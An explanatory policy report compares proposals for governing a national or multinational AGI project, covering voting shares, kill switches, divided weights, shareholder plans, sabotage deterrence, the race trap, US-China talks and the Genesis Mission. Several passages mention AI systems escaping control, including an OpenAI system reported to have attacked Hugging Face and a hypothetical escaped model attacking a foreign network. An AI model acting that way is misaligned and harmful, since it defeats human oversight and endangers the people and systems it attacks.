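Davidson and Hadshar would impose duties on a leading company to keep its competitors in business, whereas MacAskill would reward countries for not competing. The payments would come from 10 per cent of the project's equity, with half divided equally among the countries in good standing and half divided according to population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 per cent of the total equity from the equal half. A country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5 per cent. Even these small shares could be valuable, because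 the project might do most of the world's work.

The project itself would decide which countries were in good standing, so a country that had quarrelled with the United States would want to know how many votes it would take to cut it off.

### Counting the votes

Votes in MacAskill's project would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders together 15 per cent, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

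If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 points to reach two thirds. The other founders have 15 points between them, so their unanimous support would be just enough. No major decision could pass without the United States, because everyone else together has only 48 points.

However, companies and individuals who buy equity get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of the 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two thirds without any ally. It could also do so on the first day, because Forethought proposes selling the 23 per cent in stages, and unsold shares presumably have no votes. The United States would need an ally once other countries had bought more than one point, since 52 is exactly two thirds of 78.

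It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty in the appendix lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that outsiders would have none. But it also makes votes proportional to equity, and the only owners it explicitly excludes from voting are companies and individuals. The possible readings give very different results:

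| Equity that carries votes | Voting points | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The text does not specify how votes are counted, including whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all equity or only of the equity that can vote. If it means all equity, the United States would always need nearly 15 percentage points from others, and each share a company bought would make those votes harder to find.

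The separate requirement for the founders' consent would bind the United States under every reading, because it would need five founders on its side. MacAskill's proposal includes this requirement, but the voting rule in his draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so without the consent requirement, the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself if it held two thirds of the votes.

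The major decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and which limits to place on its values so that it is not loyal to one country or person. They do not include starting a larger training run, which the American majority could order alone if it followed a safety policy that two thirds of the votes had approved. The partners would therefore have more say over what a finished model is for than over whether it is safe to train. Hastings-Woodhouse would have her board decide whether training is safe.

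### Kill switches and divided keys

Voting rules would not stop a government that had decided to ignore them. MacAskill worries that the United States might wait until its partners had helped to build AGI and then take full control of the data centres. He would put half of the project's computing power in other founding countries and give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches. He does not say how many leaders would have to agree to use the switches. If one was enough, any founder could halt the project over a trade dispute, but if all nine had to agree, the United States could block their use.

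Bostrom describes a more exact mechanism that could solve this problem. Each country in a group holds a secret key, which it uses to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the project. The host could not keep the project running by cutting the cables, because the data centres would then receive no messages and shut down. It would have to alter the equipment that checks the messages, which would be easier because it owns the building.

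MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse to give others a switch for its data centres. Lukas Finnveden suggested to him a milder version, in which each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own. That would be easier to accept, but a country that broke the agreement would keep every chip it owned.

The second safeguard protects the weights. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and distribute the pieces so that decrypting them required six of the nine founders. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, can do this with the encryption key. The project hides the key as one point on a degree-five polynomial curve and gives each founder a different point on it. Six points determine such a curve, as two points determine a straight line, so any six founders can recover the key. Five points are compatible with every possible key, so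 five founders working together would learn nothing about it.

This protects weights in storage, but the developer has them in usable form during training, and chips have to decrypt them to run the model. If the founders approved a model for use in an American data centre, officials there might copy the weights while it ran. The copy would still work if the other founders later withdrew their consent. Preventing this would require chips that decrypt weights internally and never release them, and probably inspectors in the building. The draft treaty does not mention the kill switches or the divided weights, so its signatories would have no right to either.

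### Delay, theft and exclusion

One of MacAskill's own concerns is that bureaucracy could cause a project run by several governments to fall behind its competitors, or to make incompetent decisions that let AI systems escape control. He proposes giving other countries influence over only a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. Forethought describes this as the core idea of the series, because it speeds up the project and makes it easier for Washington to accept. However, it leaves the partners unable to check most of what happens. The plan might still be slow if "deployment" included every update to a model, since six governments would then have to approve each one.

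Theft is a harder problem. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it would be hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading in a multilateral project, and that this alone might be reason enough not to create one. The reply was that the project could keep its membership small, require strict security from its contractors and share only encrypted pieces of the weights, whereas Intelsat shared all its technical information. Countries in the project would also have less reason to build their own frontier models.

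Safeguards against theft conflict with safeguards against betrayal. Jeremie and Edouard Harris wanted all of a project's chips in one region for security, whereas MacAskill wants them in several countries so that no single government can seize them all. More sites mean more buildings to guard and more people with access to them.

The membership is also unrepresentative. The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population but 67 per cent of the equity, so if they all agreed, they could pass any decision without anyone else's support. MacAskill agrees that this is unjust to most of humanity. He argues that it may still be the only feasible way to give other countries a meaningful say over AGI, because the United States would not accept less influence and would otherwise probably decide everything itself. A project run by the United Nations would have more legitimacy, but he thinks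 it would be less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

### Whether the United States would agree

MacAskill's plan would appeal to the United States because it offers a monopoly on AGI that the country would largely control and others would help pay for. The project would get scarce chips first. Researchers from other countries, and Americans who distrust their president, might be more willing to work for an international project and accept its security rules.

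Other countries could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines or sell them to China. Governments could close their markets to American AI products, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or build a rival, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill would like several democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, since they could bargain better together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud’homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models, which would make the threat to build a rival more credible than it looks.

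MacAskill concedes that many of these threats seem far-fetched today. He expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is near and that whoever lacks it could lose all power. American leaders would then have more to gain from a secure supply chain, and other countries would be more willing to take extreme measures. If American leaders instead see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, the main attraction of an international project is sharing the cost. Forethought's note treats this second situation as more likely, even though an international project is less likely to emerge from it. MacAskill still tentatively considers such a project feasible.

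However, a president convinced that AGI was about to decide the balance of power might refuse to share it with anyone. MacAskill replies that the plan requires so little that modest pressure might be enough. This is plausible if the plan doesn't require the founders' consent to deployment, but then the partners have little reason to sign. If it does, the United States would give up sole control over deploying its most powerful technology.

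### Selling shares worldwide

Bostrom's open global investment proposal needs no treaty. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and investors almost anywhere could buy their shares. The host government could forbid dangerous products, halt development until a company met safety standards, and require staff vetting. It would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. Under these terms, the government would only be regulating private companies. Bostrom also allows it to go further and direct what they build, for example through a public-private partnership.

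Bostrom leaves open whether there would be one company or several. If there were one, the government might subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. Having several would be close to what already exists. When Bostrom wrote in 2025, any stock market investor could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private.

Bostrom claims this approach has several advantages over a government project. Investors, rather than taxpayers, would fund it. It would use existing, familiar company law and property rights, whereas a treaty organization would have to invent its own rules and might take years to negotiate. Rival countries could buy a stake in the leading developer, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. Bostrom doubts this would persuade them to abandon their own projects today, but thinks it might make those projects less urgent.

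He also argues that ownership through shares would be less unequal than ownership of an American national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. World share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of humanity, owned all of a national project in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

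The comparison gives reason to doubt that public ownership in one country is fair to the world, but it measures money better than influence. A poor American would have a vote in a national project, even with no shares in a company. Share classes could also concentrate control much more than profit. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share has 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would hold about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread, and suggests that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest.

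Some readers objected that the plan would make a few founders and early investors extremely rich, even though, in the critics' view, those people had increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replied that a society should hesitate to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but that a host government could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by taking an extra 10 per cent of gains above $1 trillion. He thinks the plan would fail only if such taxes came close to confiscation.

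### What shareholders could prevent

Under Bostrom's plan, a dangerous step would need the approval of both the company and the host government, so either could veto it. In a government project, only the government's approval is needed. Anthropic gave an example of what a company veto can look like in 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes.

The double veto is weaker if the two sides want the same thing, because it can stop something only while at least one side is willing and able to refuse. A single favoured company would depend on the government for subsidies and protection from competitors, so its directors would have good reason to cooperate. The government might also override them under the Defense Production Act.

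Foreign shareholders could vote for directors and on major changes to the company. If the company were a public benefit corporation, a type of business with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose, they could sue it for neglecting that purpose. Foreign governments could also regulate the company's products in their own countries. But shareholders ordinarily cannot order managers to cancel a training run, and most would learn about the run only afterwards. Investors who own shares for profit may also be especially unlikely to want a pause.

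Owning shares also wouldn't guarantee access to the models. Bostrom expects that the host might restrict exports of the best AI for military reasons, and that rivals who feared this might continue their own projects. A foreign fund could have owned a large part of Anthropic and still lost access to Fable when the American government reportedly barred foreigners from using it. The United States already has a committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks and can block a purchase or limit the investor's votes and access to information. Without special exemptions, a Chinese state fund might be allowed only a share of the profits.

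Shares carry a lower risk of theft than joint membership, because an investor doesn't need to see the weights, visit the laboratory or send researchers to work there. Bostrom thinks secrets would be much harder to keep in an international project with staff from many countries.

### If the host state breaks its promises

Both plans would give foreigners votes, profit, access and possibly some physical control, and each of these would fail in a different way if the host broke its word:

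| What foreigners would get | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | If the host breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shares of the vote for member countries, and the founders' consent to major decisions | Votes attached to shares, possibly limited by class or nationality | The host can ignore them |
| Profit | Returns for investors and a share for countries in good standing | Dividends and gains for anyone who can buy shares | Owners may win compensation, probably after years in court |
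| Access | Chips for members, and limited use of models for countries in good standing | Whatever the company sells and the host lets it export | An export ban can end it within days |
| Physical control | Half the computing power abroad, kill switches and divided weights | Perhaps some data centres abroad and keys that can halt the machines | Sites abroad remain; switches and keys work only if the host has not bypassed them |

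Britain lost its share of the atomic project because Congress had never approved the Quebec Agreement. But Senate approval of a treaty would not have made the promise permanent, because Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, which American courts will apply. The Treaty of Fort Laramie guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868, but Congress took the land in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

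Property rights would give somewhat better protection to investors who mainly want money. In 1931, in the case of a Russian shipping company, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's promise of just compensation covers friendly foreigners as well as Americans. But a country that joined to have a say over AGI would be in the same position as the Sioux, because payment would not restore its control.

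One critic told Bostrom that no foreign government could now trust an American guarantee. Bostrom answered that foreigners still buy American assets and the US government can still borrow for 30 years at ordinary interest rates, so confidence in its financial promises and property law may outlast confidence in its diplomacy. This supports his preference for shares over treaties, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because a government can have good reason to repay its debts and still seize a company it considers decisive for national security.

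Physical control of the data centres abroad is the only protection that does not depend on an American court, but the other countries would have to use it in time. If the United States had already copied the weights and had enough chips of its own, destroying those data centres would punish it but would not take AGI away. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether partners could enforce any promise against a member with a decisive advantage over them.

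Bostrom hopes that rich and influential Americans who owned shares in the company would lobby against a government that wanted to seize it. That might well protect the company as a whole, but it would protect the foreign owners less, because the government could force them alone to sell, and the American shareholders might then be able to buy the foreigners' shares cheaply.

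## How rival states would respond to a national project

Partner countries can bargain with a national AI project for votes, profits or a kill switch. A rival outside the project can build its own, steal from the first one, attack it or offer to negotiate. Davidson and Hadshar could not tell whether merging the American developers would make China race harder. A debate that began in 2025 is about the narrower question of whether a nuclear-armed rival would let an American project finish.

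### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states would sabotage a national project that sought dominance in AI, rather than let it succeed. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

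"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a government has reason to act before a rival finishes building superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the system, it could permanently dominate every other country. If it succeeds and loses control, everyone may die. The threatened government would begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' computers or power supply, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down, and a government that expects this response has good reason not to start such a project.

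Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a rival would sabotage an AI project before it produced a weapon, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a promise to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading states already face this threat of sabotage because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. They want governments to make the threat more predictable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and eventually accepting inspections.

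An openly announced American project to reach superintelligence first would fare badly under this model. China would learn the project's purpose from the announcement and its location from the construction site. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a new Manhattan Project rests on the assumption that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, without trying to prevent it. Secrecy would not help much, since Harris and Harris expect China to notice the electricity use.

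Under the model, a project's stated aims may also affect its safety. If the founding law forbade a bid for dominance and limited automated AI research, China would have less reason to attack, but only if it could check that the project obeyed the law.

### Whether the threat would work

MIRI, the institute where Barnett and Scher work, doubts that MAIM would stop dangerous AI development. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Nobody should be able to commit the forbidden act without crossing a red line, and the line must be clear and possible to monitor. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened loss must exceed what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must weigh the two when deciding how to act.

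The red line is the weakest part. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. He expects that such an effort would take months to produce superintelligence and would be visible from outside. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of them serious enough to justify an attack. And because models improve in many skills at once, a better programming model may also be a better AI researcher, even if its developer didn't intend that.

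Progress towards the line is hard to see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and can't be seen by satellite. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a national cloud computing service for a superintelligence project and attack it. Each side has a reason to strike first if it knows that the other might attack on suspicion alone.

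A single national project would partly ease the problem of monitoring frontier AI development. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, many of them spread over several sites, and one site is easier to watch than dozens. But the secrecy that usually comes with a government project would hide what happened inside the buildings.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an attacker who corrupts the model destroys only the work done since the last good copy. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' projects without stopping either. A few months' delay may not deter a government that thinks it is competing for control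 of the world. To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten its cities, army or economy, which is much more likely to start a war.

Better security would remove some of the attacker's milder options. Barnett and Scher point out that the standoff needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. The strict protection that RAND recommends for model weights could therefore reduce the risk of theft but make a project more likely to be bombed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile attack.

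Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone proposed a doctrine, so the useful task is to stabilize those threats. Deterrence also doesn't require certainty. MIRI accepts in its essay that cautious leaders might hold back if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment.

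This is a reasonable defence of planning for sabotage, but it does not show that sabotage would stop anybody. The critics' doubts should not reassure the founders of a national project, because if deterrence fails, the project faces repeated attacks from a rival that is also still racing.

### The race trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence from its supporters' own premises. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that a racing state would then have to survive three dangers in turn. Its rival may attack before the project finishes. If the project finishes, the state may lose control of the AI. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the AI may take over the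 state.

The first premise holds only if one state makes a sudden leap in capability that also defeats nuclear retaliation. If the advantage grew slowly, other states could keep up or intervene. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, neither side needs to race or attack. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even groundless fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. The belief that a first strike could succeed is therefore enough to create a danger of war, even if it is false and winning the race would not bring the expected benefit.

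Katzke and Futerman say that the United States would have no reason to race if China had not grasped the importance of superintelligence, but American leaders might want to finish before China noticed. Announcing the project would make that very difficult.

The step from these premises to war is plausible but uncertain. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which China keeps pace if it can steal from the project and may attack if it can't. Real security would fall between these extremes, and a Chinese government unsure whether the American lead was decisive might prefer to wait. In one war game about such a race, states that had fallen behind regularly went to war, while MIRI's exercises usually ended in mutual delay. Neither result is strong evidence, because players don't face the losses of a real war.

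China would also have less reason to attack if it thought it could win the AI race. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said after the September summit that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Katzke and Futerman take little comfort from this, because a race that close leaves neither side time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about losing control is stronger. A project could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up. Such fast improvement would also leave researchers the least time to develop new methods of control, and racing would pull people and chips away from that work. Katzke and Futerman show only that a race makes the control problem harder, and take no position on how hard it is.

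They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other is racing. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, so imperfect inspections would be enough. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone:

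| Value of winning alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman's example) | More than 11% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

In the last row, winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A president who expects to control the AI, avoid war and remain bound by the constitution could value winning that highly. The argument therefore persuades only leaders who already fear those dangers. Its practical use is to give leaders reasons for that fear.

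### How China organizes its AI work

China's official documents show strong state direction and many competing companies. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of general AI. But the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are mostly about using AI, with targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

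In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields that included chips, machine tools and basic software. This comes closer to a crash programme, but the measures target supplies China lacks, and the same document's plans for AI are mainly about spreading its use through the economy. None of these documents orders the companies to merge or creates a single AGI programme.

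Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance develop rival models, and several publish their weights. Some openly aim beyond AGI. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The Chinese state has ways to control such companies without owning them. Chinese law requires them to assist the intelligence services, and in 2026 Beijing blocked Meta from buying a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. By the definitions used here, this arrangement looks more like soft nationalization than centralization.

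Outsiders can only infer whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In 2024, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. China's public plans fit that judgement, but they could not reveal a secret programme, just as the American budget of 1944 did not reveal the atomic bomb project. Foreign intelligence agencies could easily miss a small secret project, but they would probably notice one at the frontier because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

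If the inference is right, China does not yet believe that superintelligence determines who rules, the belief that drives both MAIM and the race trap. An American project founded to win could change that, because it would show publicly, and at great expense, that the United States believes it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to talk about AI, but the Chinese delegation quickly turned the conversation to American export controls, according to four participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

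The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in 2026. In May Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, and in September, at the White House, they agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The American side calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the first talks are due in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's foreign ministry calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing the technology.

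The warning channel is harder to set up than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought one likely trigger for a warning was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country.

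On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the United States and China also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later the United States announced new licensing rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that China threatened countermeasures.

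The US and Chinese governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Only Bessent's version would place specific limits on what armies do. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate first session planned for November. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

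The channel could still make a national project less dangerous. In July, an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, an American company. If a model escaped from a government project and attacked a Chinese network instead, Beijing might mistake the attack for a deliberate strike, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But nothing announced so far limits what either country may train or lets either inspect the other's data centres, which is what a state considering sabotage would most want.

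### What a lead is worth

Supporters of a race often say that a lead would give the leader time to pause and make the AI safe. How much time depends on how fast the rival is moving as well as how far behind it is. Suppose China would need 12 months to match the American project at its present pace. If the project's announcement led China to pool its developers and work 50% faster, it would need only eight months. If its spies then stole half of the remaining work, it would need only four. That would be too little time to solve a six-month safety problem, which the original lead would have allowed. These numbers are invented, but they show how a national project could shorten the lead it creates.

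The project's leaders would also have to know how far ahead they were. If their estimate ranged from three months to a year, a cautious board could plan a pause of only three months. A shorter pause lowers the risk that the rival catches up, but it leaves less time for the research.

A long lead is dangerous because it gives the rival the most reason to attack. China might tolerate an American lead of three months, which it could hope to close. A lead of two years, long enough for a thorough pause, might look to China like the start of permanent domination. To avoid frightening China, the United States would have to show that it really had paused. Inspections could provide that evidence, so they are worth more to the leading state than its leaders may think.

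Politics would also make it hard to pause the project. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a president who has said this cannot easily explain why the winning side should stop. Congress would have approved the money to stay ahead, and officials who recommended a pause would get the blame if China caught up. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivalry makes governments accept a greater risk of losing control of AI, because each compares that risk with defeat rather than with safety. The project's founders could weaken this pressure by writing into law that its purpose is to develop AI safely, so that a justified pause would count as doing its job.

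Some races might still be stopped. A president with a reputation for toughness towards China might find it easier than a rival politician to defend a deal with Beijing. But that depends on who holds office, which the project's founders cannot control.

### A national project or an international halt

The most basic objection to a national project is that even very good institutions could not make it safe, because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. A board can refuse to train a model, but refusing doesn't show anyone how to give the model the right goals. Without a method for doing that, the best possible board would keep refusing, and the project would stay paused while other countries continued theirs.

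Barnett and Scher list seven things an American project would have to achieve: keep its lead, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive one, and prevent officials from seizing power. They give no probabilities, but if each had a 90 per cent chance of success and the chances were independent, all seven would succeed only 48 per cent of the time. The real chances are surely linked, since a longer lead helps with several of them, but one failure could still cause a catastrophe.

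Unlike the project Barnett and Scher describe, one that did not aim for dominance could do without a decisive lead. But it would still have to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, so they don't think a better design would be enough.

They prefer to build an "off switch" first, meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it everywhere. Governments could then use it to impose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop.

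A halt would delay the benefits of AI and would be difficult to arrange, because it would need the agreement of states that are now arguing over chips. Barnett and Scher admit it is not a complete strategy, because someone would eventually have to decide when and how to resume. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification, since a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Inspectors could check those without examining the AI in ordinary businesses or weapons. If developers learned to spread training over many small sites, or to do it with far fewer chips, the halt would become much harder to enforce.

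The choice depends mostly on how likely researchers are to solve alignment in the time that a project's lead over its rivals could give them. Someone who shares Hadshar and Davidson's low estimate of the risk from misaligned AI may see decades of delay as a large loss, while someone who expects misaligned AI by default will think a well-governed project would only reach the same disaster in a more orderly way. Safety research might settle this disagreement, but better institutions could not.

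Founders could leave both options open. A project that measured its lead, monitored its chips and kept its weights secure would already have some of the tools needed for a halt. Barnett and Scher want research into how a national project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous and change course. But if the United States offered to halt while ahead, China would have to accept second place, much as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan. China would have more reason to agree if the offer included inspections on both sides and a share of what the American project had achieved.

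## What the United States has set up so far

By December 2026 the United States had a programme that applies AI to science, a voluntary agreement with six companies, a task force that coordinates policy, and a few binding state laws. It had not halted frontier AI or founded a government project to build it. These measures are the closest thing the country has to a national AI project, and they are the baseline that the founders of a fuller one would have to improve on.

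### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its instructions are more modest. It directs the government to train models on its own scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

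The Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, runs the programme. Its under secretary for science, Darío Gil, is the director, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, pointed out that the order gives specific instructions only to the Energy Department, so wider cooperation would probably depend on Congress. More than 15 agencies had nevertheless joined by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

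Gil wants to double the productivity of the country's research and development spending within a decade. He says that spending is $1 trillion a year. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that he and two laboratory directors declined to define success as any single achievement. This makes the mission hard to evaluate, but it also leaves no single goal that a rival could reach first.

Scientists use the mission's resources through the American Science and Security Platform, which connects supercomputers, datasets, AI models and laboratory equipment. A scientist signs in once, chooses a company's model from a menu and receives a key to use it, without having to buy access. The scientist can then connect the model to simulation tools and the laboratories' data. The order set deadlines for building all this, counted from the day Trump signed it:

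| Deadline | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify the computing resources that agencies and companies could provide |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review which laboratories could let AI direct experiments |
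| 21 August (270 days) | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 24 November (one year) | Send the president the first annual report |

The Energy Department presented the platform on 22 July, a month before the deadline for a working version. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes the presentation as a pre-recorded video that came after several delays and disappointed some of the audience. A video can show how the platform is supposed to work, but not that it has solved a scientific problem. The annual report could provide better evidence, but the order requires the secretary to send it to the president, not to Congress or the public.

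The order mostly leaves the rules on data, inventions and security for the secretary to write. The secretary must draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models, decide who owns what the mission produces (including inventions from experiments that an AI directed), and vet everyone who asks for access. Outside users must obey the laws on classified information, privacy and exports. MeriTalk reports that research teams usually keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company whose trade secrets leaked would have to sue under some other law.

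All these security rules protect the mission's data and models from outsiders. None requires testing whether a model is dangerous or names anyone who could stop its training. This may be acceptable for a model that predicts how fusion fuel behaves, but it would be a serious gap if the department began to train general frontier models.

### What the mission has delivered

In the Genesis Mission's first year, the Energy Department received more than 5,000 proposals and funded 297 projects. The last 12 large awards, totaling $159 million, went to projects such as a digital copy of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and microchips that can survive in space, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department has also published a free package of guidance for researchers who use AI coding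 tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

There are few scientific results yet. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that generates and improves variations of computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist who took part, estimates in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that the work took days when it could otherwise have taken months or years. His estimate covers only one kind of programming task, and experts still have to test the code before anyone uses it.

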